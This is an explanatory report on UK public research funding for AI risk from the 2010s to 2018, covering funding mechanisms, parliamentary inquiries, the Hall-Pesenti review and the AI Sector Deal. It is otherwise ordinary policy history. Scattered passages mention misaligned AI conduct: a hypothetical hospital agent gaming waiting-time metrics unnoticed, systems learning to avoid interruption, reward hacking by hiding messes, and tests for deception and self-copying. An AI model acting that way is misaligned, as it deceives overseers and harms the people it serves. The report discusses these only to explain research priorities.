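# UK public research funding for AI risk before the AI Safety Institute

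## How British public research money is given out, and what counts as AI risk

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from a driverless car misjudging a junction to operators losing control of an advanced system. For most of the 2010s, public money for this work in the United Kingdom came through the bodies that fund the rest of British science, above all the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of computer science.

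In 2020 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, put £33 million into research on trustworthy autonomous systems (University of Southampton, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, 2020). In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the broadly trained models behind chatbots (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). Yet no public funder appears to have run a dedicated programme before then on keeping highly capable AI under human control, and it is unclear why.

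### Who decides

British governments have long said they follow the Haldane principle, which holds that researchers rather than ministers should choose which projects get public money. David Willetts (2010), then the universities and science minister, set out a working version in a written statement to Parliament. Under it, ministers decide the total science budget and how to divide it between the research councils, the national academies and university research funding. They do not choose projects or recipients, or set priorities within a council's allocation.

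Willetts also allowed a middle ground, in which a government may have national priorities and ask the councils how they can contribute. His examples were an ageing population, energy supply and climate change. The councils then choose the projects. So a minister who worried about advanced AI in the 2010s could properly have asked for a programme on it, but could not have chosen the grants.

Not everyone reads the principle this way. The blog Soft Machines, in *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, distinguishes a strong version, under which nobody outside science should steer it, from a weak one that protects only the choice between individual proposals. Recent governments have favoured the weak version, and Parliament put something close to it into section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*. That section defines the principle as being that decisions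 on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review (assessment by other experts). Ministers must "have regard to" this when they make grants to UKRI or give it directions. But section 102 allows them to direct how UKRI allocates and spends its grant, and UKRI must comply. This leaves ministers a good deal of room to steer money towards a subject.

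The same Act created UKRI. Until 2018, seven research councils each had their own royal charter and coordinated their work through a partnership called Research Councils UK. The Act dissolved the councils and the government's innovation agency as separate bodies and re-established them as committees of UKRI, under largely the same names. A ninth committee, Research England, funds English universities. EPSRC therefore appears as a funder both before and after 2018, first as an independent body and then as part of UKRI.

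UKRI had a budget of £9.6 billion in 2023-24, of which EPSRC spent about £1.8 billion on grants, according to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over responsibility for science from the business department in February 2023. It makes the main decisions on UKRI's budget and each council's share of it, with advice from UKRI.

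Government departments also fund research directly, and the Haldane principle does not apply to that funding, as Willetts said in 2010. In 2013 he went further and claimed that government had the right to decide how to spend about £1.5 billion of capital outside the protected science budget, according to Times Higher Education's *Outside the ring-fence, beyond Haldane* (2013). By then, ministers had chosen eight technologies for investment, including robotics and autonomous systems.

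The £33 million went to a programme that had competed against other bids inside the research system. Ministers decided to give the £100 million to a taskforce that reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Comparing the two sums therefore partly means comparing two groups of decision-makers, who answered to different pressures and could move at different speeds.

### From an idea to a grant

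Researchers can propose their own topic for an EPSRC standard grant, a scheme long known as responsive mode. Reviewers comment on each proposal and a panel ranks it against others. An EPSRC manager, the head of theme, then funds proposals in ranked order until the money runs out. EPSRC's *How we allocate our research budget* describes this process. The University of Cambridge's notice of the scheme, *EPSRC responsive mode standard research grant* (2023), listed artificial intelligence among the eligible fields and invited high-risk, high-return research.

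A computer scientist who wanted to study the control of advanced AI could apply for funding without waiting for a programme on it, but had to persuade a panel. In 2023-24 UKRI funded 22% of the applications it assessed across all subjects.

Funders can also choose the topic first and invite proposals within it. UKRI has called this "targeted" funding since April 2025, and calls the open kind "applicant-led" (*Funding modes*). EPSRC may issue such a call to fill a gap researchers have pointed out, address a long-term industry problem, or support a government priority. One such call, which the University of Cambridge listed in *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), offered up to £20.5 million for seven research groups, or roughly £3 million each over 42 months. Funders still use peer review to pick the winners of a themed call, but only from proposals that fit the theme.

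A large strategic programme may contain several calls and run for years. The autonomous systems money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, £831 million that UKRI spread over 34 programmes in two waves, in 2018 and 2019. No single council or department owned the money. Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova (2026), in *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*, found that this made the councils less possessive than usual and more willing to back problems that crossed disciplines.

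Rosemberg and Brown (2021), in *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*, reconstructed how programmes were chosen. For the second wave, which included the autonomous systems programme, the chief scientific advisers of the government departments drew up about 80 priorities and compared them with about 80 possible bids from the councils. Several rounds of meetings reduced these to 13 top priorities and 5 second-tier ones. A selection panel took this list into account, and 14 of the 19 programmes the panel funded were on it. The panel had more freedom than the guidance suggested, because its members discussed the bids instead of scoring and ranking them as planned.

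Many programme leads also told the evaluators that the deadlines were too short to devise anything new, so people tended to submit ideas they had already developed that were "looking for a home". This gave an advantage to fields with an organised research community and a proposal already written. The autonomous systems programme fits this pattern, since it grew out of a submission by researchers to EPSRC's Big Ideas scheme, according to EPSRC's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*. A subject could miss out because nobody had a bid ready, as well as because the advisers did not rate it or the panel turned it down.

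The National Audit Office estimated that in 2023-24 around £1 billion went to curiosity-driven research, around £300 million to grants aimed at the councils' own priorities, and around £500 million to grants that UKRI ran for government departments. The categories are rough and leave out much of UKRI's spending, but the figures show that open competition was a major route for funding.

### Assurance, ethics and alignment

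Funders and ministers have used words like "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" for at least three kinds of work.

Assurance means producing evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here it mostly concerns autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that sense their surroundings, adapt and act with little or no human control. AI ethics is research and guidance on fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and other effects of AI on people. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of the concern behind alignment is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual tasks, though researchers also study alignment in weaker systems.

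Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. In one week, 1,000 patients arrive, and 50 of them are seriously ill. The model puts 46 of the 50 in the urgent queue, above the minimum of 45 that the hospital had required.

An assurance researcher would ask how strong that result is as evidence. The model met its specification this week, but would it do so in winter, at another hospital, or when a blood pressure reading is missing? The researcher would also ask whether the nurses have time to catch the four patients it missed, and whether 45 was a sensible requirement.

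Someone working on AI ethics would ask who the four were. If all of them spoke little English, the system is unfair even though its average is acceptable. They would also ask whether patients know that a model is ranking them, whether anyone can explain a ranking to a family, and who is responsible if a patient dies.

Alignment researchers ask what a model has learned to aim at in training. A model trained on past records may have learned to predict which patients doctors admitted rather than which patients needed care, and the two differ whenever the wards are full. In a narrow model like this one, the problem is real but manageable, and it overlaps with the assurance researcher's doubt about the requirement. It becomes harder if the hospital hands the whole department to a general-purpose AI agent and rewards it for short waiting times. The agent could cut the recorded waits by delaying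 registration, and if it understood the hospital better than the managers did, they might never notice. Alignment researchers look for ways to train such an agent to serve the patients, and to detect and correct failures in that training.

The official vocabulary does not distinguish between these. EPSRC's head of AI and robotics said in 2020 that the autonomous systems programme would make systems "safe, reliable, resilient and operate in line with human values". The last phrase could come from an alignment paper. But the same statement, which the University of Southampton published, said the purpose of greater trustworthiness was to lower the barriers to adoption, and the programme's planned applications included vehicles, healthcare and financial services. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* describes two tests of trustworthiness, neither of which is specific to systems more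 capable than their overseers. One is formal assurance and certification, and the other is the judgement of users, industry and the public.

The government's definition is wider still. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological, social or economic. All three researchers at the hospital are doing AI safety by that definition. In the passage nearest to alignment, on loss of control, the department proposes to test whether advanced systems can deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

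### Counting the money

This report uses two totals for AI risk funding. The broad total includes every public award whose stated purpose is to understand, prevent or reduce harm from AI, including awards for assurance, ethics and alignment. The narrow total includes only awards that aim to keep AI systems to their intended goals, or under human control, using methods meant to work even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Both totals exclude awards to build better AI that might improve safety only as a by-product. Money from charities and companies is counted separately because this report is about what public funders chose to do.

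This report classifies funding by the purpose the funder gave when it committed the money, because later descriptions can differ, as they did for the taskforce's £100 million. In April 2023 the UK government said the taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", though the announcement also promised work on safety and reliability. By November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was citing the whole £100 million as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. The broad total can include that sum only as an upper limit. The narrow total can include only any part that went to questions such as loss of control, and neither document gives a figure for that.

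On the broad count, the two sums add up to as much as £133 million. The narrow count excludes the £33 million programme as a whole, although a single project within it could still qualify, and includes an unknown fraction of the £100 million. People who disagree about whether Britain funded AI safety generously or hardly at all before the institute may therefore be working from the same accounts.

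Individual grants are harder to count than programmes. The National Audit Office found that UKRI only developed a way to sort its grants by theme in 2024, using an algorithm that reads titles and descriptions. About 15% of grants, mostly smaller and older ones, lack a full description, and a modest alignment grant from the early 2010s could easily be among them. English universities also receive about £2.5 billion a year in block grants that are not tied to particular projects, and alignment work that a lecturer did in time paid for by these grants would not appear in a list of awards. Large programmes, by contrast, produce calls for proposals, budgets and press releases. A search that finds neither programmes nor grants for alignment is therefore fairly good evidence that there was no dedicated programme, but much weaker evidence that nobody received an individual grant.

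## Robotics funding and the 2016 parliamentary inquiry

British ministers had a policy on robots before they had one on artificial intelligence. In November 2012 George Osborne, the chancellor, included "robotics and autonomous systems" among eight technologies in which he thought Britain could lead the world. Willetts made the case for all eight two months later in a pamphlet called *Eight Great Technologies*. People in the digital industries more often spoke of "robotics and AI", according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The two labels covered much the same technology, but the government's choice suggests it was thinking mainly of machines that move.

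### RAS 2020 and EPSRC's spending

In 2013 a group of academics and industrialists formed a special interest group on robotics with support from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. In July 2014 the group published a national strategy, *RAS 2020*. Drawing on work by the consultancy McKinsey, it estimated that robotics and autonomous systems would affect global markets by $1.9 trillion to $6.4 trillion a year by 2025, and it called for Britain to take a share.

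The group made eight recommendations, none of which called for research into safety. It wanted more investment in research facilities, skills and regional clusters, and it wanted funders to work together so that ideas could move smoothly from the laboratory to a commercial product. It also proposed a leadership council of senior people from industry, universities and government. Other recommendations dealt with European partners, foreign investors and "grand challenges" for the field. The only two that came near the subject of risk were to keep talking to standards bodies and regulators, such as the Civil Aviation Authority, and to do more public outreach, partly to understand people's concerns and partly to change their perceptions.

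The strategy had little official standing. Rob Buckingham, who helped write it, told MPs that the government had neither requested nor paid for it (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Greg Clark, then the science minister, promised in March 2015 to set up the leadership council, but the government changed after the election that May and the council was never set up. When MPs asked why, the business department replied that "things have moved on" and pointed to a meeting of senior officials from across government.

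*Robotics automation and artificial intelligence*, a letter from the Prime Minister's scientific advisers at the Council for Science and Technology, had similar priorities: a focus on key challenges, facilities for turning research into products, and a better supply of skilled people. ABB Robotics, which sells industrial robots, complained that academics interested in advanced machines had driven the strategy, with little input from manufacturers. If so, university roboticists already had an organised community with a written plan, which many later bidders to the Strategic Priorities Fund lacked.

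Philip Nelson, chief executive of EPSRC and chair of Research Councils UK, told the MPs that EPSRC had between £30 million and £40 million of "current investment" in the field. Research Councils UK's written evidence put the figure at £33.8 million, three times the 2010 level. Both figures seem to describe the value of grants then running, not a year's spending. The government had added about £25 million of capital funding in 2013. Other funding included £19 million for four centres for doctoral training (university centres that train cohorts of PhD students in one field), £11 million for five projects on autonomous vehicles with Jaguar Land Rover, and about £500,000 for a network linking the main university groups. Some of these sums may overlap, so adding them together could overstate the total.

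Nelson thought Britain was at risk of falling behind. He said South Korea had spent $100 million a year for about a decade. The Council for Science and Technology calculated in 2015 that 80% of UK robotics research funding came from the European Union.

Few of the awards discussed in the inquiry had safety as their main purpose. An exception was an EPSRC network on verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification is what its users need. In joint written evidence, AAAI, an international society of AI researchers, and UKCRC, a British committee of computer scientists, called the network a first step towards dealing with the safety, legal, ethical and trust issues around robots and AI. It belongs in the broad total for AI risk funding. Most of the other £33.8 million probably belongs in neither total, since Nelson said it was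 meant to build expertise in robotics and get industry to use it.

### The Principles of Robotics

In 2010, EPSRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council ran what RCUK (2013) called a Robotics Retreat, to push researchers to think more broadly about the ethical and social effects of their work. The participants agreed on five principles to replace the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

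Under Asimov's laws, a robot must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The laws bind the robot. The retreat's principles bind the people who design, sell and use it:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
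2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use a deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users. It should be plain that a robot is a machine.
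5. It should be clear who is legally responsible for any given robot.

The first three principles loosely follow the order of Asimov's laws. His ban on robots harming people becomes a limit on what designers may build, the robot's duty to obey becomes its owner's duty to obey the law, and the robot's duty to protect itself becomes ordinary product safety.

This made sense for the robots of 2010, and it meant that no company could blame its machine. But the principles work best when designers know what they have built, and a developer can accept full legal responsibility for a learning system without knowing what goals it has learned. The third principle covers assurance, but none of the five treats alignment as a separate problem.

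### The hearing of 24 May 2016

The Commons committee took up robotics and AI after asking the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, which the government could not produce. The inquiry opened in March 2016, the month AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. MPs asked for evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues, and received 67 submissions.

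Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair, opened the first hearing with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". She asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, where the field stood. Jennings said that narrow AI was already in everyday use, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, repeatedly raised the issue of control, first asking whether the public feared that people were creating something they might be unable to control. Nelson called such fears understandable and pointed to regulation, verification and validation in response. He said that trials of driverless cars in California had shown lower accident rates than ordinary driving, and that if developers could prove that the technology worked and the process was properly managed, "those fears should be put aside".

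Dowd then asked how to ensure that a learning system learns "what was intended", which is close to a definition of alignment. Stephen Muggleton, representing AAAI, replied that engineers needed a way to find exactly where a system had failed so that they could retrain it. That helps once somebody has noticed the failure, but noticing it may be the main difficulty when the system is more capable than the people checking it.

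He next asked about software that keeps changing after release, given that even ordinary software is rarely free of faults. Jennings said that engineers willing to pay for the right tools can prove that a fixed program will do certain things and never do others. He said scientists had no general method of doing this for systems that adapt, and that the problem needed basic research. Nelson agreed and called it "a fundamental problem in science".

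Within a few minutes, Nelson had given verification as the reason not to fear a loss of control and had agreed that nobody knew how to verify learning systems in general. The two statements are compatible, because he had made the first conditional on the work being done, but the fears remain until somebody does it. Dowd did not press the point and asked instead who should write the standards.

Graham Stringer, another Labour MP, apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question" of whether AI could get out of control as it does in the film. Buckingham said that too much science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth, and that "Terminator" was a very long way off. Jennings doubted that it would trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. Nelson said only that the future was hard to predict and that good regulation would prevent such scenarios. The film was probably an unhelpful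 comparison, because its weapons system becomes self-aware and turns on humanity, whereas the problem Dowd had described doesn't require self-awareness.

Dowd tried once more, asking whether engineers could build in something like Asimov's laws, with a ban on harming people that overrides everything else. Nelson was reluctant to recite the EPSRC principles from memory but referred him to them, although they are guidelines for engineers rather than rules to build into a machine.

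The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity's long-term future. When Blackwood asked him how close general-purpose AI was, he cited surveys of people working in the field. On average, they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of doing so in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists about it, though they also know the technology better than outsiders do. Few MPs would have guessed these odds from Jennings's phrase "an extremely long way away", but Jennings had given no number, so it is unclear how far the two men disagreed.

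Stringer asked how anyone could verify that a system able to learn and plan was still doing what its makers intended. "There should be more research on exactly that question", Cotton-Barratt said. He said people understood the learning algorithms but not how the resulting systems made their decisions, and that better tools for seeing inside them would make it easier to trust them with autonomy. Blackwood asked who was working on this. Cotton-Barratt said researchers could either work out in general what properties an automated system would need or add checks to the machine learning systems people were already building. He thought there was a little work of the first kind, and he did not know how much there was of the second.

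Was it too early for such research, Blackwood asked, or were too few people doing it?

"It is mostly that not enough people are doing it", he replied. He granted that for most technologies such research would be too early, because it is easier once there is something built to study. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be extreme enough to justify designing ahead.

Chris Green, a Conservative, later asked about "value alignment" between machines and human morals. Cotton-Barratt said that this was a main concern of people who worried about AI's long-term effects, and that they were still drawing up research agendas for systems too powerful for people to understand and monitor fully. Making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, he said, but he did not think anyone should assume it was easy. At the hearing, which the head of EPSRC also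 attended, he asked for public support, saying the government could help by backing academic research or perhaps through studies of its own.

AAAI and UKCRC disagreed in their written evidence. They wrote that superintelligent AI was many decades away, because fifty years of exponential growth in computing hardware had brought no matching growth in machine intelligence. They saw more danger in AI that was "too dumb rather than too smart", because people would watch a program win at Go and assume that other systems understood more than they did. They also worried that the public might reject robots as many had rejected genetically modified crops.

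Neither forecast rested on strong evidence. The surveys recorded opinions, and the hardware argument depended on the coming decades resembling the previous five. Yet the two sides had similar views on what to study. AAAI and UKCRC wrote that verification of these systems was "still very much in its infancy", and that systems able to adapt, plan and learn would need new methods. Jennings wanted basic research on the same problem. A programme on verifying learning systems would have given all of them part of what they wanted. Cotton-Barratt went further, asking for work on systems that did not exist yet and that people might be unable to monitor.

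Arguments like his had already reached the government. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014, on innovation and risk, included a case study on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

### The committee's report

The committee published its conclusions on 12 October 2016. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said when presenting them that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in Star Wars, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

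The chapter on ethical and legal issues opens with a passage headed "Safety and Control". In it the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for methods to verify that AI works as intended and does not behave in unwanted or unpredictable ways. In evidence the committee quoted, Innovate UK saw "no clear paths" to verifying systems whose behaviour changes over time, and David Lane, a roboticist at Heriot-Watt University, wrote that traditional methods could not be extended to them. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, partly blamed the lack of such methods on his own field, where researchers had pursued slightly better scores on well-defined tasks and treated interpreting their algorithms as secondary.

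The committee cited two pieces of alignment research from June 2016 as evidence of progress. In the first, DeepMind and Oxford academics were looking for a way for people to interrupt an AI system repeatedly without it learning to avoid being interrupted. The second was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described several ways a learning system can go wrong by accident. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or earn its reward by covering up a mess instead of clearing it. They also asked how people can supervise a system when they have time to check only a little of what it does, how it can explore safely, and what happens when its surroundings differ from those it was trained in.

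The committee mentioned the paper in one sentence and cited it again in a note on "safe exploration" in its account of a visit to DeepMind. It did not ask whether anyone in Britain should be funded to work on such problems. Its conclusions treated verification, a gap in scientific knowledge, as one of several "key ethical issues", alongside bias, privacy and accountability. The committee wanted ongoing monitoring of them all so that the need for governance could be kept under review.

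That body was to be a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", set out principles, and advise the government on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression". Its members would include computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, charities and the public. The terms were broad enough to include AGI, and a commission advising on limits to AI's progress would almost certainly have had to consider it. But the committee gave the commission no research budget and no power to award grants.

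The risk researchers had asked for something similar. In joint evidence, the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The committee took up that idea but cited the joint evidence for nothing else. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, also wrote in a personal capacity. His submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the inquiry's question about social, legal and ethical issues, not the one about research funding. On the robotics side, Winfield answered the same question at the request of EPSRC and its robotics network, in *Written evidence submitted to the UK Parliamentary Select Committee on Science and Technology*.

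In its funding chapter, the committee found that shortages of funding, leadership and skilled people were holding back robotics. It recommended the leadership council that Clark had promised, a national strategy with the government's financial backing, and a national robotics institute or "catapult", a centre where companies and researchers work side by side. It argued that Britain would otherwise miss out on productivity gains. The chapter did not ask for safety research, though a national strategy could have included it.

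Research Councils UK had also asked for a flagship institute, to bring technologies to market faster and inspire research that might open up new markets. At the hearing Nelson imagined about six hubs, each for an area of British strength such as surgical robots or autonomous cars, at a cost of "hundreds of millions". He thought the institute could also handle ethics and regulation. He said the need for money to get technology into industry was about equal to the need to solve the "very fundamental issues" discussed that day, which included verification. This was the closest anyone from the research councils came to asking for safety money, and the committee did not pursue it.

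### The government's reply

The government's reply came out on 16 January 2017 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Turing Institute had already written to welcome the idea of a commission. According to a report on algorithms that the UK Parliament published in May 2018, ministers left the matter to the Royal Society and the British Academy, which they said were already working on it.

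The two academies were in fact working on data governance. Their project's leaders, Genevra Richardson and Ottoline Leyser, welcomed the reply in a statement from the British Academy (2017). They described the risk of technologies "analysing huge amounts of potentially sensitive data". The academies' June 2017 report set out principles for data protection but, as MPs noted in their algorithms report, did not tackle algorithms more generally. The academies also had no brief to advise on limits to AI.

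Earlier in 2016 the committee had also called for a Council of Data Ethics to address the balance between privacy, security and public benefit. The government agreed, and by October was setting it up within the Turing Institute. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that such a council was probably enough for now, since data science and AI used many of the same algorithms, but that they might need to revisit the question in a few years. In April 2017 the Royal Statistical Society, which had first proposed the council, was still arguing in *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* that one "would be helpful". Ministers first announced a public advisory body covering AI in November 2017, when they promised £9 million for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

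## The Hall-Pesenti review and the government's AI programme, 2017 to 2018

By the time ministers promised money for a data ethics centre, they also had an outline of a plan for AI research, which came from a review of how to grow the AI industry. The government had commissioned the review in early 2017 as part of its industrial and digital strategies, a minister later told the House of Lords in a debate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018).

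Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, co-led the review with Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the technology division of the company BenevolentAI. The departments for business and digital policy asked them how AI could "best thrive and grow in the UK".

### The 18 recommendations

Hall and Pesenti published *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* in October 2017. The headline figure was the £630 billion that AI might add to the economy by 2035, which appears in the first sentence of the UK government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). Six months later, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* instead used a forecast by the consultancy PwC of £200 billion, or 10% of GDP, by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may not measure the same thing, but the threefold gap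 suggests that neither was very reliable.

The 18 recommendations came under four headings: data, skills, research and uptake. Pesenti summarised them as three "fundamentals", which were better access to data, more people with AI skills and wider use of AI. On research, which was not one of the three, he and Hall proposed that the Alan Turing Institute become the national institute for AI as well as data science, that universities adopt clearer terms for licensing inventions and forming companies, and that public bodies coordinate their demand for computing power.

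The proposals on skills probably mattered more to university laboratories. Hall and Pesenti asked for at least 200 more PhD places in AI and for an international fellowship scheme, which became the Turing AI Fellowships. They did not say what the new researchers should study, so a student with one of these places could work on alignment, if a supervisor was willing, or on an unrelated topic such as targeted advertising.

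In their recommendations on the uptake of AI, Hall and Pesenti proposed an AI Council to bring together industry, universities and government. They also wanted the Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, to write guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. Of the 18 recommendations, this was the most closely related to AI risk, and none was for research into the safety or control of AI systems.

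Guidance on explaining a model's decisions addresses a different problem from controlling the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to turn down a loan application and tells the applicant that the reason was two missed payments. The applicant can check that fact and challenge it. But the explanation covers only one decision, and the bank cannot learn from it what objective the model acquired in training or how the model would behave in a recession.

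In the press release, the government mostly described safety as a benefit of AI. It said driverless cars would make the roads safer and computer vision would improve safety by monitoring CCTV. The only risk it linked to a recommendation concerned the use of data in AI, which was to be "safe, secure and fair".

### What Hall and Pesenti left out

Hall and Pesenti recognised that AI raised ethical and societal questions, but called them "beyond the scope and the expertise" of their review, which also left out robotics.

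Until then, British officials had mostly discussed the risks of AI, including the problem of verifying learning systems, under those two headings. That problem therefore fell outside the review, even though the review made recommendations on AI research, without anyone needing to decide that it was unimportant.

Ministers said in the Sector Deal that other reviews had covered robotics. They named *RAS 2020*, which had not recommended any safety research, and *Made Smarter*, a review of digital technology in manufacturing.

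On ethics, Hall and Pesenti expected the governance of AI to follow from the governance of data. Ministers had taken a similar view that January, when they left the Commons committee's proposed AI commission to two academies that were working on data. This approach had some justification, because most commercial AI systems of 2017 learned from large collections of records, and many of the harms people worried about, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, came from what those records contained and who could see them.

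Rules about data mainly determine who may collect, share and use it. A hospital can obtain accurate records lawfully and still train a model that learns the wrong aim from them. In the Sector Deal, ministers praised a new version of AlphaGo that had taught itself to beat the original. It learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, so data governance would hardly have applied to it.

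The review also treated public trust as a condition of growth, because people who distrusted AI would be slow to use it or share their data. That gave companies a commercial reason to care about fairness and privacy, but much less reason to care about failures that no customer had yet experienced.

### The AI Sector Deal

The government turned the review into a funded programme, the Sector Deal, in April 2018. The business secretary, Greg Clark, and the digital secretary, Matt Hancock, signed the foreword with Hall and Pesenti. Pesenti was by then vice president of AI at Facebook.

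The UK government valued the package at up to £0.95 billion, with up to £603 million newly allocated and up to £342 million from existing budgets. These sums include contributions from industry and universities, so public spending was lower. National Technology News' *UK seals £1bn AI deal* put the private share at almost £300 million. The £0.95 billion excludes a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles.

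The main items connected with research and new applications were:

| Item | Public money | Money from industry and partners |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC research in data science and AI | £300 million | not stated |
| EPSRC's 159 grants in AI technologies | £83 million | not stated |
| Centres for doctoral training | £100 million | about £60 million |
| Robotics and AI in extreme environments | £93 million | £69 million |
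| Alan Turing Institute | £42 million | £30 million |
| AI in services such as law and insurance | up to £20 million | up to £12 million |
| Technology for public services (GovTech) | £20 million | not stated |

Some of these items may overlap, and ministers had announced several of them before, so the columns should not be added up.

None of the items was for research on the safety or control of AI. The programme on extreme environments came closest in wording, as it aimed at "safer working practices" in places such as nuclear sites, offshore platforms and deep mines. Its robots were meant to keep people away from dangerous surroundings, so the programme belongs in neither the broad nor the narrow total for AI risk funding.

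The 159 EPSRC grants averaged about £520,000, enough for a small team. Some may have dealt with verification or even alignment, but ministers listed them by field rather than purpose, so we can't tell from the deal whether any did.

The doctoral funding followed the review closely. Ministers promised to increase the number of extra studentships to 200 a year by 2020-21 and to support at least 1,000 PhD students at any one time by 2025. EPSRC was to distribute the places through a competition for new centres, and it eventually backed 16 AI centres with up to £100 million, enough for 1,000 PhDs over five years, according to the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal*. The fellowships, which began with a plan for 10 researchers, received £46 million. The stated purpose of both schemes was to attract and train talent.

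The deal also created two bodies. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, inside government, would carry out the programme. The AI Council, with senior figures from industry and universities and ministers also represented, would oversee progress and advise. Ministers planned the council's first meeting for spring 2018 but were still considering its terms and members in June. Tabitha Goldstaub eventually chaired the council, Hall became its skills champion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, became an adviser to the Office for AI. The council issued its best-known advice, a roadmap for AI, in 2021.

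### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Ministers assigned the ethical questions to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Sector Deal described its job first as advising on the ethical use of data, "including for AI", and later as ensuring "safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation". By the time the UK government published *AI Sector Deal one year on*, the centre was giving independent advice on how to "enable and ensure" safe and ethical uses of AI, so it had to both encourage the technology and restrain it.

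The centre was an advisory body and did not have a grant budget like a research council's, but ministers said it would commission some research and analysis on the effects of data and AI. They had promised it £9 million, equivalent to about 1.5% of the new money in the Sector Deal. National Technology News printed the figure with a dollar sign, almost certainly by mistake.

The centre's stated purpose justifies counting up to £9 million in the broad total, but nothing in these descriptions justifies including it in the narrow one. The word "safe" allowed the centre to look at loss of control if its leaders wanted to, but unlike the commission MPs had proposed in 2016, it was not given the task of advising on limits to AI's progress.

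### The House of Lords inquiry

While Hall and Pesenti were working on their review, the House of Lords appointed a committee on AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. It was asked to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI, and one of its five main questions was what the risks were and how to avoid them. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses.

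The committee's members also met people who took general AI seriously. In September 2017 they visited DeepMind, where they spoke to Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. According to the committee's note of the visit, the company's objectives included developing the first "general purpose learning machine" able to adapt to any task. In November they went to Cambridge and met academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

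The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018, the same month as the Sector Deal. The committee said it would use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise, because these had advanced quickly while there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. It cited one piece of written evidence for this, by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

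In its summary, the committee said it had discussed the prospect of superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The report's chapter on mitigating risk has sections on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

History was one reason for caution. The committee had asked Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a PhD student at King's College London, to research earlier British policy on AI, and published the results as an appendix. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had told the Science Research Council that general-purpose AI was unlikely in the twentieth century, if possible at all. The appendix called his assessments "arguably prescient" and added that many people in the field still did not think general-purpose AI was feasible.

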